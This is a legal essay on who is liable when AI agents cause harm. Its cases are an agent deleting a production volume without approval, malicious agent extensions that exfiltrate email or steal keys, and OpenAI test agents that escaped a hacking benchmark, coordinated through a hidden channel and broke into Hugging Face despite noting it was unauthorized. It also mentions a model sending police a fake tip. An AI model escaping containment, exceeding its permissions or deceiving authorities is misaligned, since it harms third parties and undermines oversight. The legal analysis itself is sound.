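In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) would hold people who use an AI system to objective standards. The standard is usually reasonable care, but it is higher where the law would demand more of a human in the same role, such as a trustee. Their central principle is that nobody should owe less care because they used a program instead of a person.

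A careful programmer would not have deleted a volume with a key found in an unrelated file without first checking what was on it. If PocketOS must answer for the agent as it would for that programmer, it is responsible for the mistake even if all its own decisions were sensible. Ayres and Balkin also describe a milder rule, under which a deployer is liable only for failing to train or supervise the system properly. PocketOS's liability would then depend on how it handled the key and the backup. The stricter rule follows better from their principle, since otherwise a company could reduce its liability by replacing its staff with agents. Ayres and Balkin offer less guidance on how to divide liability among the four companies, beyond the point that each firm's duty depends on its role.

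Yao's theory is mainly about that division. It separates three kinds of interaction. A person who directs every step is using a tool, and ordinary product law applies. When a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps, the two are planning jointly, and Yao borrows the rule for independent contractors. The user generally isn't liable for methods it neither controlled nor approved, and responsibility moves towards whoever gave the agent such unconstrained powers. When the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it, it has drifted, and the developer should be strictly liable for the design. A court would sort cases by putting four questions to the agent's log:

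| Question | PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Did a person set a goal? | Yes, a routine task in the test environment |
| Do ordinary steps connect that goal to the harmful act? | Probably, because the agent was trying to clear an obstacle to the task |
| Was the act within the permissions granted? | Disputed, because the key allowed it but nobody had given the agent the key for this task |
| Did the agent cross a high-risk line without confirmation? | Yes, the deletion appeared irreversible and affected other businesses |

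The answers suggest joint planning. Cursor would then bear much of the responsibility for letting the agent send such a command without approval, and PocketOS would bear some for leaving the key where the agent could access it.

The line between joint planning and drift is a problem because it depends on the agent's log. If the log contains a plausible reason for a deletion, the agent has chosen a bad method, and its developer is judged by the control test. If the log contains no reason, the developer is strictly liable. A developer could therefore improve its legal position by training the model to write better justifications, without making it any safer. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or self-serving, but a fluent, useless explanation is harder to detect than a missing one.

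Yao is more convincing on automatic modes. A user who lets an agent act without asking may have to bear more of the loss, but only if the choice was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. Switching on "send replies automatically" would not excuse a design that lets an agent publish false accusations about someone. By that standard, a mode that a product switches on by default should add little to the user's share of the loss, because the user never chose it.

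Gervais and Nay draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same agency law. They argue that greater autonomy shifts risk towards the principal, because someone who delegates discretion accepts how the agent uses it. A broad instruction makes the deployer liable for a wider range of acts. PocketOS would be liable to the rental firm because the agent was doing PocketOS's work when it deleted the volume. The written rules would not change that, since an employer is liable when its driver speeds on a delivery, even if it had forbidden speeding.

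Yao compares drift to what the law calls a frolic. If an employee takes the company van to visit a friend, for example, the employer isn't liable. The comparison is strained because an employee on a frolic is serving their own purpose, and an agent that misjudges a task usually has none. The PocketOS agent, for example, was still trying to finish its work.

The two theories conflict less if they are applied to different claims. Gervais and Nay's rule is better for the rental firm's claim, because the firm chose neither Cursor nor the key and should not have to reconstruct an agent's reasoning before anyone pays. Yao's questions are more useful afterwards, when PocketOS and the other three companies argue over who should ultimately bear the loss, though by then they will also be arguing about their contracts.

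### Contracts between developers and deployers

Developers' standard terms usually move losses to the deployer in three ways. A cap limits what the deployer can recover from the developer. An indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses, often requires the deployer to pay if someone else sues the developer over the deployer's use of the product. Use restrictions prohibit certain tasks or require human review, and a deployer that breaks them weakens its claim against the developer and may trigger the indemnity.

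The indemnity matters most when an outsider is harmed. In the earlier example of a stranger's $1,000,000 loss, the developer's share was $600,000. If the deployer had agreed to indemnify the developer for all such claims, the deployer would bear the whole loss, even if the stranger sued the developer directly, provided the deployer could pay. Courts in many states will not enforce an indemnity for a party's own negligence unless the wording is clear. Large AI developers often promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but they seldom offer comparable protection for a destroyed database.

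Restrictions on use can also conflict with a developer's advertising. If a developer sells an agent for unattended work but requires constant supervision in its terms, customers may claim that it misled them. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation describes "Destructive Guardrails" that "can stop" commands that might destroy live systems. Cursor's lawyer would emphasise the word "can", while PocketOS's lawyer would ask what customers were supposed to understand by "guardrails".

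Individuals get standard terms they cannot negotiate. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Someone paying $20 a month whose agent erased their family photographs could have claimed at most $240 under that cap.

American consumers can waive many legal protections. In most states they can accept software "as is", without any promise about its quality. They can also agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator and give up the right to join a class action. The US Supreme Court upheld such terms in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). For a $240 claim, losing the right to join a class action may matter more than the cap, because few people will pursue such a small sum alone.

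Some rights are much harder to sign away. Courts generally won't let a seller's disclaimer defeat an injured person's product liability claim, and sales law presumes that a term excluding damages for injury from consumer goods is unfair. The limits on excusing gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, which Delta relies on against CrowdStrike, also protect consumers. In 2025 the California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* that a damages cap cannot limit liability for wilful injury, even in a contract between businesses. Most agent accidents involve no wilful injury, and a user who loses photographs to an ordinary mistake will probably be held to the cap.

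## When are extension authors and extension marketplaces liable?

Someone harmed by a bad extension may struggle to find anyone worth suing. The author may be anonymous, or a volunteer who gave the code away, and the marketplace may have listed it for free. American law holds dishonest authors liable but careless ones only sometimes, and a federal statute protects marketplaces from many claims over what they list. The agent's developer is often a more promising defendant because it decided how much an extension could do once installed.

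### Harmful extensions so far

In September 2025 a developer uploaded a connector called postmark-mcp to npm, a public registry of free code. It let agents send email through the Postmark email service, and the early versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside server. Koi, the security company that found the line, called postmark-mcp the first malicious connector of its kind in real use. Postmark was not involved and said the author had impersonated the company.

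The extent of the harm is uncertain. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but this relies on guesses that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox, which sells secure email, puts total downloads at 1,643. Koi also suggests that users had months to come to trust the connector, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, which would have given them two days.

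The next case, a much larger one, involved OpenClaw. Its extensions, called skills, consist mainly of written instructions that the agent reads, and users share them through a marketplace called ClawHub. In early February 2026, Koi reported that it had examined all 2,857 skills then listed and found 341 malicious ones, about one in eight. According to SC Media, 335 of them seemed to come from a single campaign. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that other analysts soon traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own ratings. Their skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. An attacker needed only a single file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

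More recently, attackers have copied existing skills and added malicious code later, according to Zenity Labs research described in TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of copies had 1.7 million downloads, although attackers can inflate that number too.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), the largest survey, covers 65,175 ClawHub skills listed in June 2026. It found that 85% of the readable ones contained text associated with sensitive powers, such as running commands or using the network. Many useful skills need such powers, but users had little help judging the skills, since 78% of all listings had neither a star nor a comment.

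The three automated scanners that ClawHub used disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered. Two reviewers examined 180 skills by hand and marked those that deserved a closer look, a broader category than malicious skills. The best scanner caught 61% of the marked skills and the worst caught 22%. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files Xiong and Zhang could match exactly, so these rates may not hold for the whole marketplace.

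### Who is at fault?

An extension can be involved in a loss without being the cause of it:

| What went wrong | Who is at fault | The victim's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The author meant harm, as with postmark-mcp | The author | Finding the author and collecting the money |
| The author was careless, for example by writing users' keys to a public log | The author, and perhaps a deployer that ignored a warning | The licence, the economic loss rule and the fact that the extension was free |
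| The agent misused a sound extension, for example by running a clearly labelled delete tool on the wrong database | The agent developer, the deployer or both | Reconstructing why the agent did it |
| Someone took over a sound extension | The attacker, and anyone who carelessly left the account or server open | Working out whose security failed |

A licence that disclaims liability does not protect a malicious author, because courts do not let people contract out of their own fraud. When the harm comes from carelessness, it is harder to tell whether the author or the agent was at fault. If a tool labelled "tidy old records" permanently deletes them, the description is a fault in the extension, because the agent relies on it. An agent developer can also break an extension that used to work. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that a large rewrite of OpenClaw made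 many existing skills fail at once. If one of those skills then did something harmful, its author could fairly blame the rewrite.

In the clearest example of a takeover, Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about eleven hours on 29 October 2026, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. The extension tried to open a hidden way into users' computers. At most 5,000 users were affected. The break-in failed on most machines because of errors in the attacker's code, so many victims could claim little beyond the cost of cleaning up.

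Product liability generally requires a defect that existed when the product left the seller, and the extension Anthropic published was sound. Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the attacker put the altered copies directly into the marketplace's file storage, using a credential found in data taken from Cursor's systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) adds that Cursor traced the original intrusion to a key compromised at its supplier Fireworks AI. A victim would therefore bring a claim against Cursor first, and Cursor might then bring one against Fireworks. If the attacker had instead guessed the extension author's password, the author's security would be in question.

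### The component-parts rule

When an agent misuses a sound extension, the extension author's best defence is section 5 of the Third Restatement. It makes a commercial supplier of a part liable in two situations. Either the part itself is defective and causes the harm, or the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the larger product, and the integration created the defect that caused the harm. A supplier that only sold a sound part is not liable when someone else builds a dangerous machine with it.

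The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corp.* (2001). Davis worked on a line of metal presses at a microwave oven factory. Komatsu made the presses and fitted each with a light curtain, which stopped the line if anything broke an infrared beam. Another company's robot stood in the path of the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. Davis reached in to clear some scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. His own expert criticised the line as a whole but had no complaint about the press itself.

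A federal trial judge had ruled for Komatsu, and the appeals court asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether state law recognised the rule. It said yes, as had every other court that had considered the issue. The usual reason for the rule is that, without it, a supplier would have to pay experts to check machines it had no part in designing.

A database connector with a clearly labelled delete tool is like Komatsu's press, and an agent that runs the tool without approval is like the line with the curtain off. The connector's author would normally not be liable. Under the Restatement's commentary, building a part to the buyer's specification or giving technical advice about it is not substantial participation, so merely following the Model Context Protocol should not be either. An author that worked with the agent's developer to let the delete tool skip the approval step would be much more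 likely to be liable.

The argument about cost applies well to extensions, because one connector may work with dozens of agents that its author has never seen. But the author knows that a language model will decide when to call the tool, and that language models make mistakes. A court could reasonably ask whether a delete tool built for language models should offer a way to undo the deletion. If it should and doesn't, the connector itself is defective, and the author is liable under the first part of the rule.

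### Must an agent developer guard against bad extensions?

The maker of a finished product is liable for its defective parts, even if it bought them from someone else. A carmaker, for example, is liable to a driver injured by defective brakes that another company made. Whether an agent's developer is similarly liable for a defective extension depends on whether the extension is part of the agent or a separate product.

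An extension that comes installed with the agent looks like a component of the product. One that the user adds later looks more like an accessory bought separately, such as a roof rack for a car, although a skill is more closely involved in the agent's operation because the model uses its text to decide what to do. Some skills may not be products at all, since a page of instructions resembles the mushroom encyclopedia in *Winter*. The aeronautical charts in that case are a better comparison, however, because an agent uses the instructions to carry out a task.

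Courts are reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable for harm caused by another company's product. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for such harm unless its own product contributed substantially to it or the manufacturer participated substantially in creating a harmful combination of products. The U.S. Supreme Court went slightly further in a maritime case, *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Companies had sold the Navy equipment that needed asbestos to work, often leaving the Navy to add it. The Court held that a manufacturer must warn of such a danger if its product requires the dangerous part, it has reason to know of the danger, and it has no reason to think users will realise it. No agent requires a malicious extension, so victims could use the ruling only by analogy.

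A victim has a stronger claim against the agent's own design. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that OpenClaw does not isolate a skill from the agent's authority, so whoever controls an installed skill controls everything the agent can reach. OpenClaw also connects to ClawHub by default, and a user can install a skill by asking for it in ordinary words. If the request is ambiguous, the agent picks the marketplace's top search result. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that users of two related agents, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, have to install the ClawHub connection themselves. ZeroClaw also lets its owner restrict which outside commands can use the network. These agents are good evidence that a safer alternative design was practical.

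Some weaknesses can be fixed only by the agent's developer. *Plugin4Shell*, by the security company AIR, describes one in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini that let an attacker replace a trusted extension with a malicious one without the user doing anything. According to AIR, no marketplace could fix it, and users had to update the agent.

A developer that invites strangers to extend its agent should therefore have to limit what a bad extension can do, but not guarantee that every extension is good. In the invented example, the confirmation step would hold delete commands from extensions as well as from the agent's built-in tools, so the developer would get protection against bad extensions without paying another $4,000. The step would not have helped postmark-mcp users, who wanted their emails sent and could not see the extra recipient unless the agent displayed it.

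### Authors who give their work away

Most extension authors charge nothing, and many publish the source code under an open-source licence, which usually excludes liability for any damage. Like other licence terms, this exclusion can bind a deployer but not a stranger.

However, section 5, like the rest of American product liability law, covers only those in the business of selling or distributing products. That excludes a programmer who publishes a weekend project, but it may include a company that gives its extension away. Postmark, for example, offers a genuine free connector to people who use its email service, and a court could easily treat the connector as part of Postmark's business. Against a volunteer, the stranger has to prove negligence, and the strongest claim would be that the author knew of a dangerous flaw and warned nobody.

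European law draws a similar line more explicitly. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not cover free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the defect. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar exemption for non-commercial open-source software. It also sets lighter rules for "open-source stewards", which are organisations other than manufacturers that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A foundation that maintained a popular agent could be one. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report some exploited vulnerabilities, but regulators cannot fine it under the Act.

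The argument for protecting volunteers from liability is that they earn nothing to cover the risk, and that a business can inspect their code before relying on it. The inspection argument is weaker for agents, because users may install a skill with one sentence and never open the file, and strangers harmed by the agent have no chance to inspect it. Still, strict liability would do little for those strangers, since few volunteers could pay a large award, and it would discourage careful volunteers as well as careless ones.

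Europe's line is better if the law applies it based on what people do rather than what they charge. Volunteers should remain liable for deliberate harm and for concealing dangers they know about. A company that bundles a free extension, or uses it to attract customers to a paid service, should be liable for defects in the extension. This approach leaves a gap when a hobbyist runs a free agent with a free extension and damages someone's server. The victim can sue the hobbyist for negligence, and perhaps the developer of the model, which is usually a commercial company even when the agent is free.

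### *Bolger v. Amazon* and the courts that disagreed

When the author cannot be found, the marketplace may be the only business left to sue. Angela Bolger was in that position. She said that a replacement laptop battery she bought on Amazon exploded and burned her. The listing named the seller as "E-Life", a fictitious name for a Hong Kong company that never appeared in court. Amazon argued that it had only run the website.

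In *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020), the California Court of Appeal held that Amazon could be strictly liable if a battery that Bolger bought from a third-party seller on its site was defective. Amazon had stored the battery, taken Bolger's money and shipped the parcel in its own packaging, and it allowed the seller to contact her only through Amazon. The court also relied on the purposes of product liability. Amazon might be the only company an injured customer could reach. It could also press sellers to improve safety and pass the cost back to them, since its contract required sellers to indemnify it and larger ones to carry insurance.

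A second California appeal court agreed in *Loomis v. Amazon.com LLC*, a case about a hoverboard. The law firm Horvitz & Levy notes that Justice Wiley defended the result as a way to minimise the social cost of accidents. But Wilson Sonsini's *Are online marketplaces liable for product defects* reports that most jurisdictions to consider the question confined liability to the manufacturer and the third-party seller. In *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021), for example, a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control that Amazon had stored and shipped for a third party. The Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon was not a seller because it had never held title to the product. Software marketplaces would have an even stronger defence under that test, since a download normally gives the user a licence and transfers no title.

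Law professor Eric Goldman objected in *Amazon Is Strictly Liable for Marketplace Items* that rulings like *Bolger* would lead to "the inevitable demise of online marketplaces". He was too pessimistic about Amazon, which still runs its marketplace in California, but his warning applies better to a free registry such as ClawHub. ClawHub could press authors to improve safety by refusing to list their skills, but it has no sales fee from which to pay damages, and an indemnity from an anonymous account is worthless. *Bolger* fits a store that vets extensions, sells them and keeps a share of the price much better.

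### The Section 230 defence

A marketplace for extensions has a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which says that an online service may not be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. This defence seldom works for defective physical products. In *Bolger*, a case about an exploding laptop battery, the court held that the statute did not protect Amazon because the claim was about Amazon's own part in the sale.

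App stores have had more success. In *Hadona Diep; Ryumei Nagao v. Apple, Inc* (2024), two users sued Apple over losses from Toast Plus, a malicious app they had downloaded from its store. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, held that Section 230 barred seven of their claims, including negligence, because they blamed Apple for approving the app, monitoring it poorly or failing to remove it, which the court regarded as publishing decisions. Section 230 did not bar three consumer-protection claims, because they concerned Apple's own statements about the safety of its store. The court added that Apple's terms could not excuse its own false statements, but it found the complaint too vague and let the plaintiffs rewrite it.

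The decision is not binding precedent, but it is consistent with other rulings that Goldman lists in *Section 230 Protect Apple’s App Store from Claims Over Cryptocurrency Theft*. If courts follow it, the victim of a ClawHub skill that stole passwords could not sue the marketplace for listing the skill, and perhaps not for ignoring complaints about it.

Section 230 does not always protect marketplaces. In litigation over casino-style games, a judge partly denied Apple the defence where the plaintiffs alleged that app stores had acted like bookmakers. Apple (2026) took that dispute to the Ninth Circuit, whose ruling could affect any marketplace that handles payments for extensions. Courts may also treat ranking as unprotected. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a different federal appeals court held that an app's recommendations were the company's own speech and so fell outside Section 230. On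 that reasoning, a marketplace might be liable for putting a malicious skill at the top of its search results, particularly if agents install the top result automatically.

The defence also looks weak for Cursor, which never decided to publish the altered Claude Code extension. A user would claim that the company failed to protect its own servers, a duty it has whether or not it publishes anything.

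### Reviewing, signing and removing extensions

In the United States, checking extensions generally doesn't make a marketplace liable for the harmful ones it misses, because Section 230 covers careless reviews as well as careful ones. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued in a brief to the Ninth Circuit that the test of how far this protection should reach is whether it spares moderators from having to choose between reviewing content and avoiding liability.

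A marketplace takes on more risk when it advertises its checks. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal, and a California court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation. A "verified safe" badge on an extension makes a similar promise, and would often be unreliable. Xiong and Zhang estimate that 24% of the skills in their pool that no scanner had flagged still deserved human review. They suggest that marketplaces show which scanner checked what, and when, which would also be legally safer than a single badge.

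A digital signature can show only that a file came from a particular account and that nobody has changed it since. If Cursor's program had required a valid signature from Anthropic, it could have rejected the altered extension. A signature would not have exposed postmark-mcp, because its author added the malicious line himself.

Removing a bad extension carries little legal risk, but it does not delete the copies people have already installed, as Koi pointed out when postmark-mcp's author took it off npm. A marketplace that knows who installed a malicious extension can warn them, as Cursor promised to do. If it stays silent, it may lose its Section 230 immunity. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue a networking site for models because the site allegedly knew two men were using it to find victims and had not warned its users. Section 230 did not apply because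 she was not asking the site to remove anything.

Reviewing every skill by hand would be expensive. ClawHub grew by about 350 skills a day between March and June 2026, and reviewing each for an hour would have taken about 44 people working eight-hour days. But the most popular 1% of skills, about 650, accounted for 21% of all downloads, and the top 10% for 47%. A marketplace could therefore review a skill by hand once it passed a set number of downloads, and again whenever the author changed it. Attackers who inflated their download counts would then trigger a review of their own skills.

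## Who pays when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer system?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face has no clear right to compensation under American law, though the case ought to be easy. OpenAI built the model, ran it and chose its safeguards, with no customer, extension author or marketplace to share the blame, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. The main obstacle is that the hacking statutes require intent or knowledge, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the break-in. Two proposals in Congress would make such claims easier, one of them even when the developer was careful.

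### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well the company's models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 exercises in which an agent must exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have, to see the models' full ability. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and agents that got stuck on these began to look for the answers elsewhere. They exploited flaws in a service inside the test environment to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another.

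On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. Over the next few days, agents used these and previously unknown security flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They collected keys to its databases and cloud services, obtained some private data, and copied private test material into a public dataset. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but kept going because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found those answers.

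Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. The company later counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. A lawsuit described in Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) alleges that about 1,200 agents used the hidden message channel and about 700 of them joined the attack.

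Hugging Face detected the intruders, stopped them and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, and the company traced the attack to its test the next day. It then quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed some training and began requiring monitoring of models' written reasoning in a wider range of tests. It also gave Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defence (OpenAI, 2026), and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for collaborating.

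Other incidents came to light afterwards. Constantin reports that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a registry of free code, in May and had also targeted Australian government websites. According to a headline published alongside *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), the agents also accessed data at the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department site. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

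### Authorisation and intent in federal hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is mainly a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. It would suit Hugging Face well, because the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems counts as a loss. Hugging Face could sue without arguing about whether data is property, but it would have to show that someone intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation or went beyond the access they had.

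Lack of authorisation is easy to show here, since the agents used other people's credentials and broke through security controls. It is harder to show when an agent misuses a key that its deployer gave it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The US Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. An agent that has a valid key to a customer's database and deletes the wrong records is in a similar position.

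Courts also have to decide whose permission counts when a user sends an agent to someone else's website. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company that logged in to Facebook with its users' consent violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Amazon objected on similar grounds to Perplexity's shopping agent, which enters Amazon accounts with customers' permission, but an appeals court ruled against Amazon on 5 August 2026. A Senate bill, S. 5051, would give users a right to delegate to an agent. Large platforms would have to deal with that agent on the same terms as the user, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Neither the Amazon ruling nor the bill would help OpenAI, because nobody with a right to enter Hugging Face's servers had given OpenAI's agents permission.

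Intent is the main obstacle. OpenAI told its agents to hack, but only inside the test. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the agents carried on. If an employee had written that, it would be strong evidence of intent, and the employer might be vicariously liable. But an AI agent is not a legal person, so a court would probably have to find intent among OpenAI's staff.

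Hugging Face could point out that an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet in late May, and that the company resumed its tests in July after the agents caused an outage. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the earlier activity was. Courts disagree about whether they may combine what different employees of a company knew. Even if they may, knowing that agents can get online does not amount to intending them to enter a particular company's servers. The Act also bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, so Hugging Face could not use it to sue OpenAI for training the model carelessly.

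### Negligence and the other tort claims

Negligence does not require intent, and much of the evidence for it comes from OpenAI's own account. The May sightings make it hard to call an escape unforeseeable, as does the finding, reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that training may have inadvertently rewarded agents for probing and exploiting their surroundings.

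OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on most of its internal coding agents but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is evidence of both carelessness and causation, although the current version may be better than the one OpenAI had in July. OpenAI can fairly say that it could not measure a model's full hacking ability with every safeguard on. This explains why it let the models attempt attacks, but it is a weak reason for not monitoring them, because monitoring need not change how well an agent performs.

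Hugging Face's main difficulty would be that its loss may count as purely financial. Californian law generally requires people to take reasonable care that their own activities don't injure strangers, but it rarely extends that duty to purely financial loss. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost income because of a gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face's servers probably still worked after the attack, so OpenAI could describe the cost of investigators and new credentials as purely financial. Hugging Face would answer that the agents had interfered directly with its property, unlike a gas leak that keeps customers away from a shop.

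That argument resembles trespass to chattels, an old legal claim for interfering with someone's movable property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. The California Supreme Court held that this was not a trespass because the emails neither damaged the company's computers nor impaired how they worked. Agents that took control of servers did something much more serious than sending emails, but the claim might not cover agents that only read data. It also normally requires an intentional act, which raises the same problem as the federal statute.

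Product liability looks unpromising because OpenAI never sold the research model that led the attack. Hugging Face might instead argue that testing hacking agents, like blasting with dynamite, is an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make OpenAI liable however careful it was. Courts reserve this rule for uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even with reasonable care, and they usually apply it to injury and property damage. OpenAI's finding about its monitors would weaken this argument. If ordinary monitoring would have stopped the attack, such testing may be safe enough when a company does it properly, and negligence is the better claim.

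OpenAI might also try to reduce any damages by blaming Hugging Face for its security flaws. Since those flaws were previously unknown, OpenAI would have to show that a reasonably careful company would have found them. The exposed credentials would be weak evidence that Hugging Face was careless, because a user may have leaked them.

### Does current law leave a gap?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc reports. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, was more optimistic at a Senate hearing on 30 September. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he called the common law, which judges develop case by case, "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. He suggested that victims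 could use state tort law, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use its power against unfair and deceptive business practices.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Ohm accepts that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The gap in liability that Weil describes is clearest when the developer has been careful. Suppose a company monitors its tests and isolates its agents as well as anyone knows how, and an agent still breaks into a hospital's network. The hacking statutes don't apply because nobody intended the break-in, and the hospital has no negligence claim because nobody was careless.

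The Hugging Face intrusion is a poor example of that gap, because OpenAI had warnings and did not use an available precaution. A court could make OpenAI pay for much of the damage with a small change to existing rules, such as treating the takeover of a server as harm to property. Judges made a larger change when they let people injured by faulty products sue makers they had no contract with. But courts can make such changes only when someone sues, and Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, has not.

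Anthropic's fake police tip shows another limit of the hacking statutes. Knowingly giving the police false information can be a crime, but that crime doesn't depend on entering a computer without permission. If such a tip led to an innocent person spending a night in a cell, a claim against the developer would have to rest on negligence, unless someone at the company knew what the model was doing.

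### The lawsuit and the government inquiries

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 over its agents' breach of Hugging Face, although the agents never touched LASST itself. According to a CNBC report cited by Constantin, this is the first public case to seek to hold an AI developer liable for its rogue systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it had stepped in because Hugging Face was doing nothing, for what he called "structural reasons". OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

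LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing others to access them, without permission. That law lets the owner of a computer sue for damages. Because LASST is not the owner, it relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims over business practices that break other laws. Private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law can obtain an injunction or the return of their own money, but not damages. LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's computers, directly or through its agents.

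The suit faces three main difficulties:

- **Standing.** LASST must show that it lost money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the intrusion. In a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission. OpenAI may reply that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work.
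- **Knowledge.** The complaint cites AB 316, California's bar on blaming an AI system's autonomy, but that does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, which is part of what LASST has to establish. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of knowing that hundreds of agents were out of control.
- **The remedy.** LASST has to persuade the court that the conduct is likely to happen again, and OpenAI will point to its new controls. Judges also dislike orders that simply tell a defendant to obey the law. Since the requested order covers only "knowingly" entering computers, the parties might have the same argument after the next escape.

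AB 316 is also weaker for LASST because it refers to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the agents harmed Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the legislature didn't mean to count a few diverted working days as harm. Hugging Face would avoid both this problem and the standing problem if it sued.

Much of LASST's evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report and from a separate investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that some agents recognised that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". A company that publishes a frank account of an incident helps other companies avoid the same mistake, but it also gives claimants much of the evidence they need. If lawsuits become common, developers will have a reason to publish less, unless the law requires them to report incidents.

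Governments have broader powers than LASST. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. On 28 September he asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, according to Bot Mutiny. That order would be drastic because a judge would have to supervise a company's research before any trial. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October.

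Bot Mutiny reports that the FTC has confirmed it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. To show that a practice is unfair, the agency must prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that the benefits don't outweigh the injury. The agency doesn't have to prove intent, so an unfairness claim could cover careless testing. But the US Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the agency could not use its usual route to federal court to recover consumers' money. An FTC victory might change how developers run their tests without getting compensation for anyone harmed by a past intrusion.

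### The Hawley–Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act

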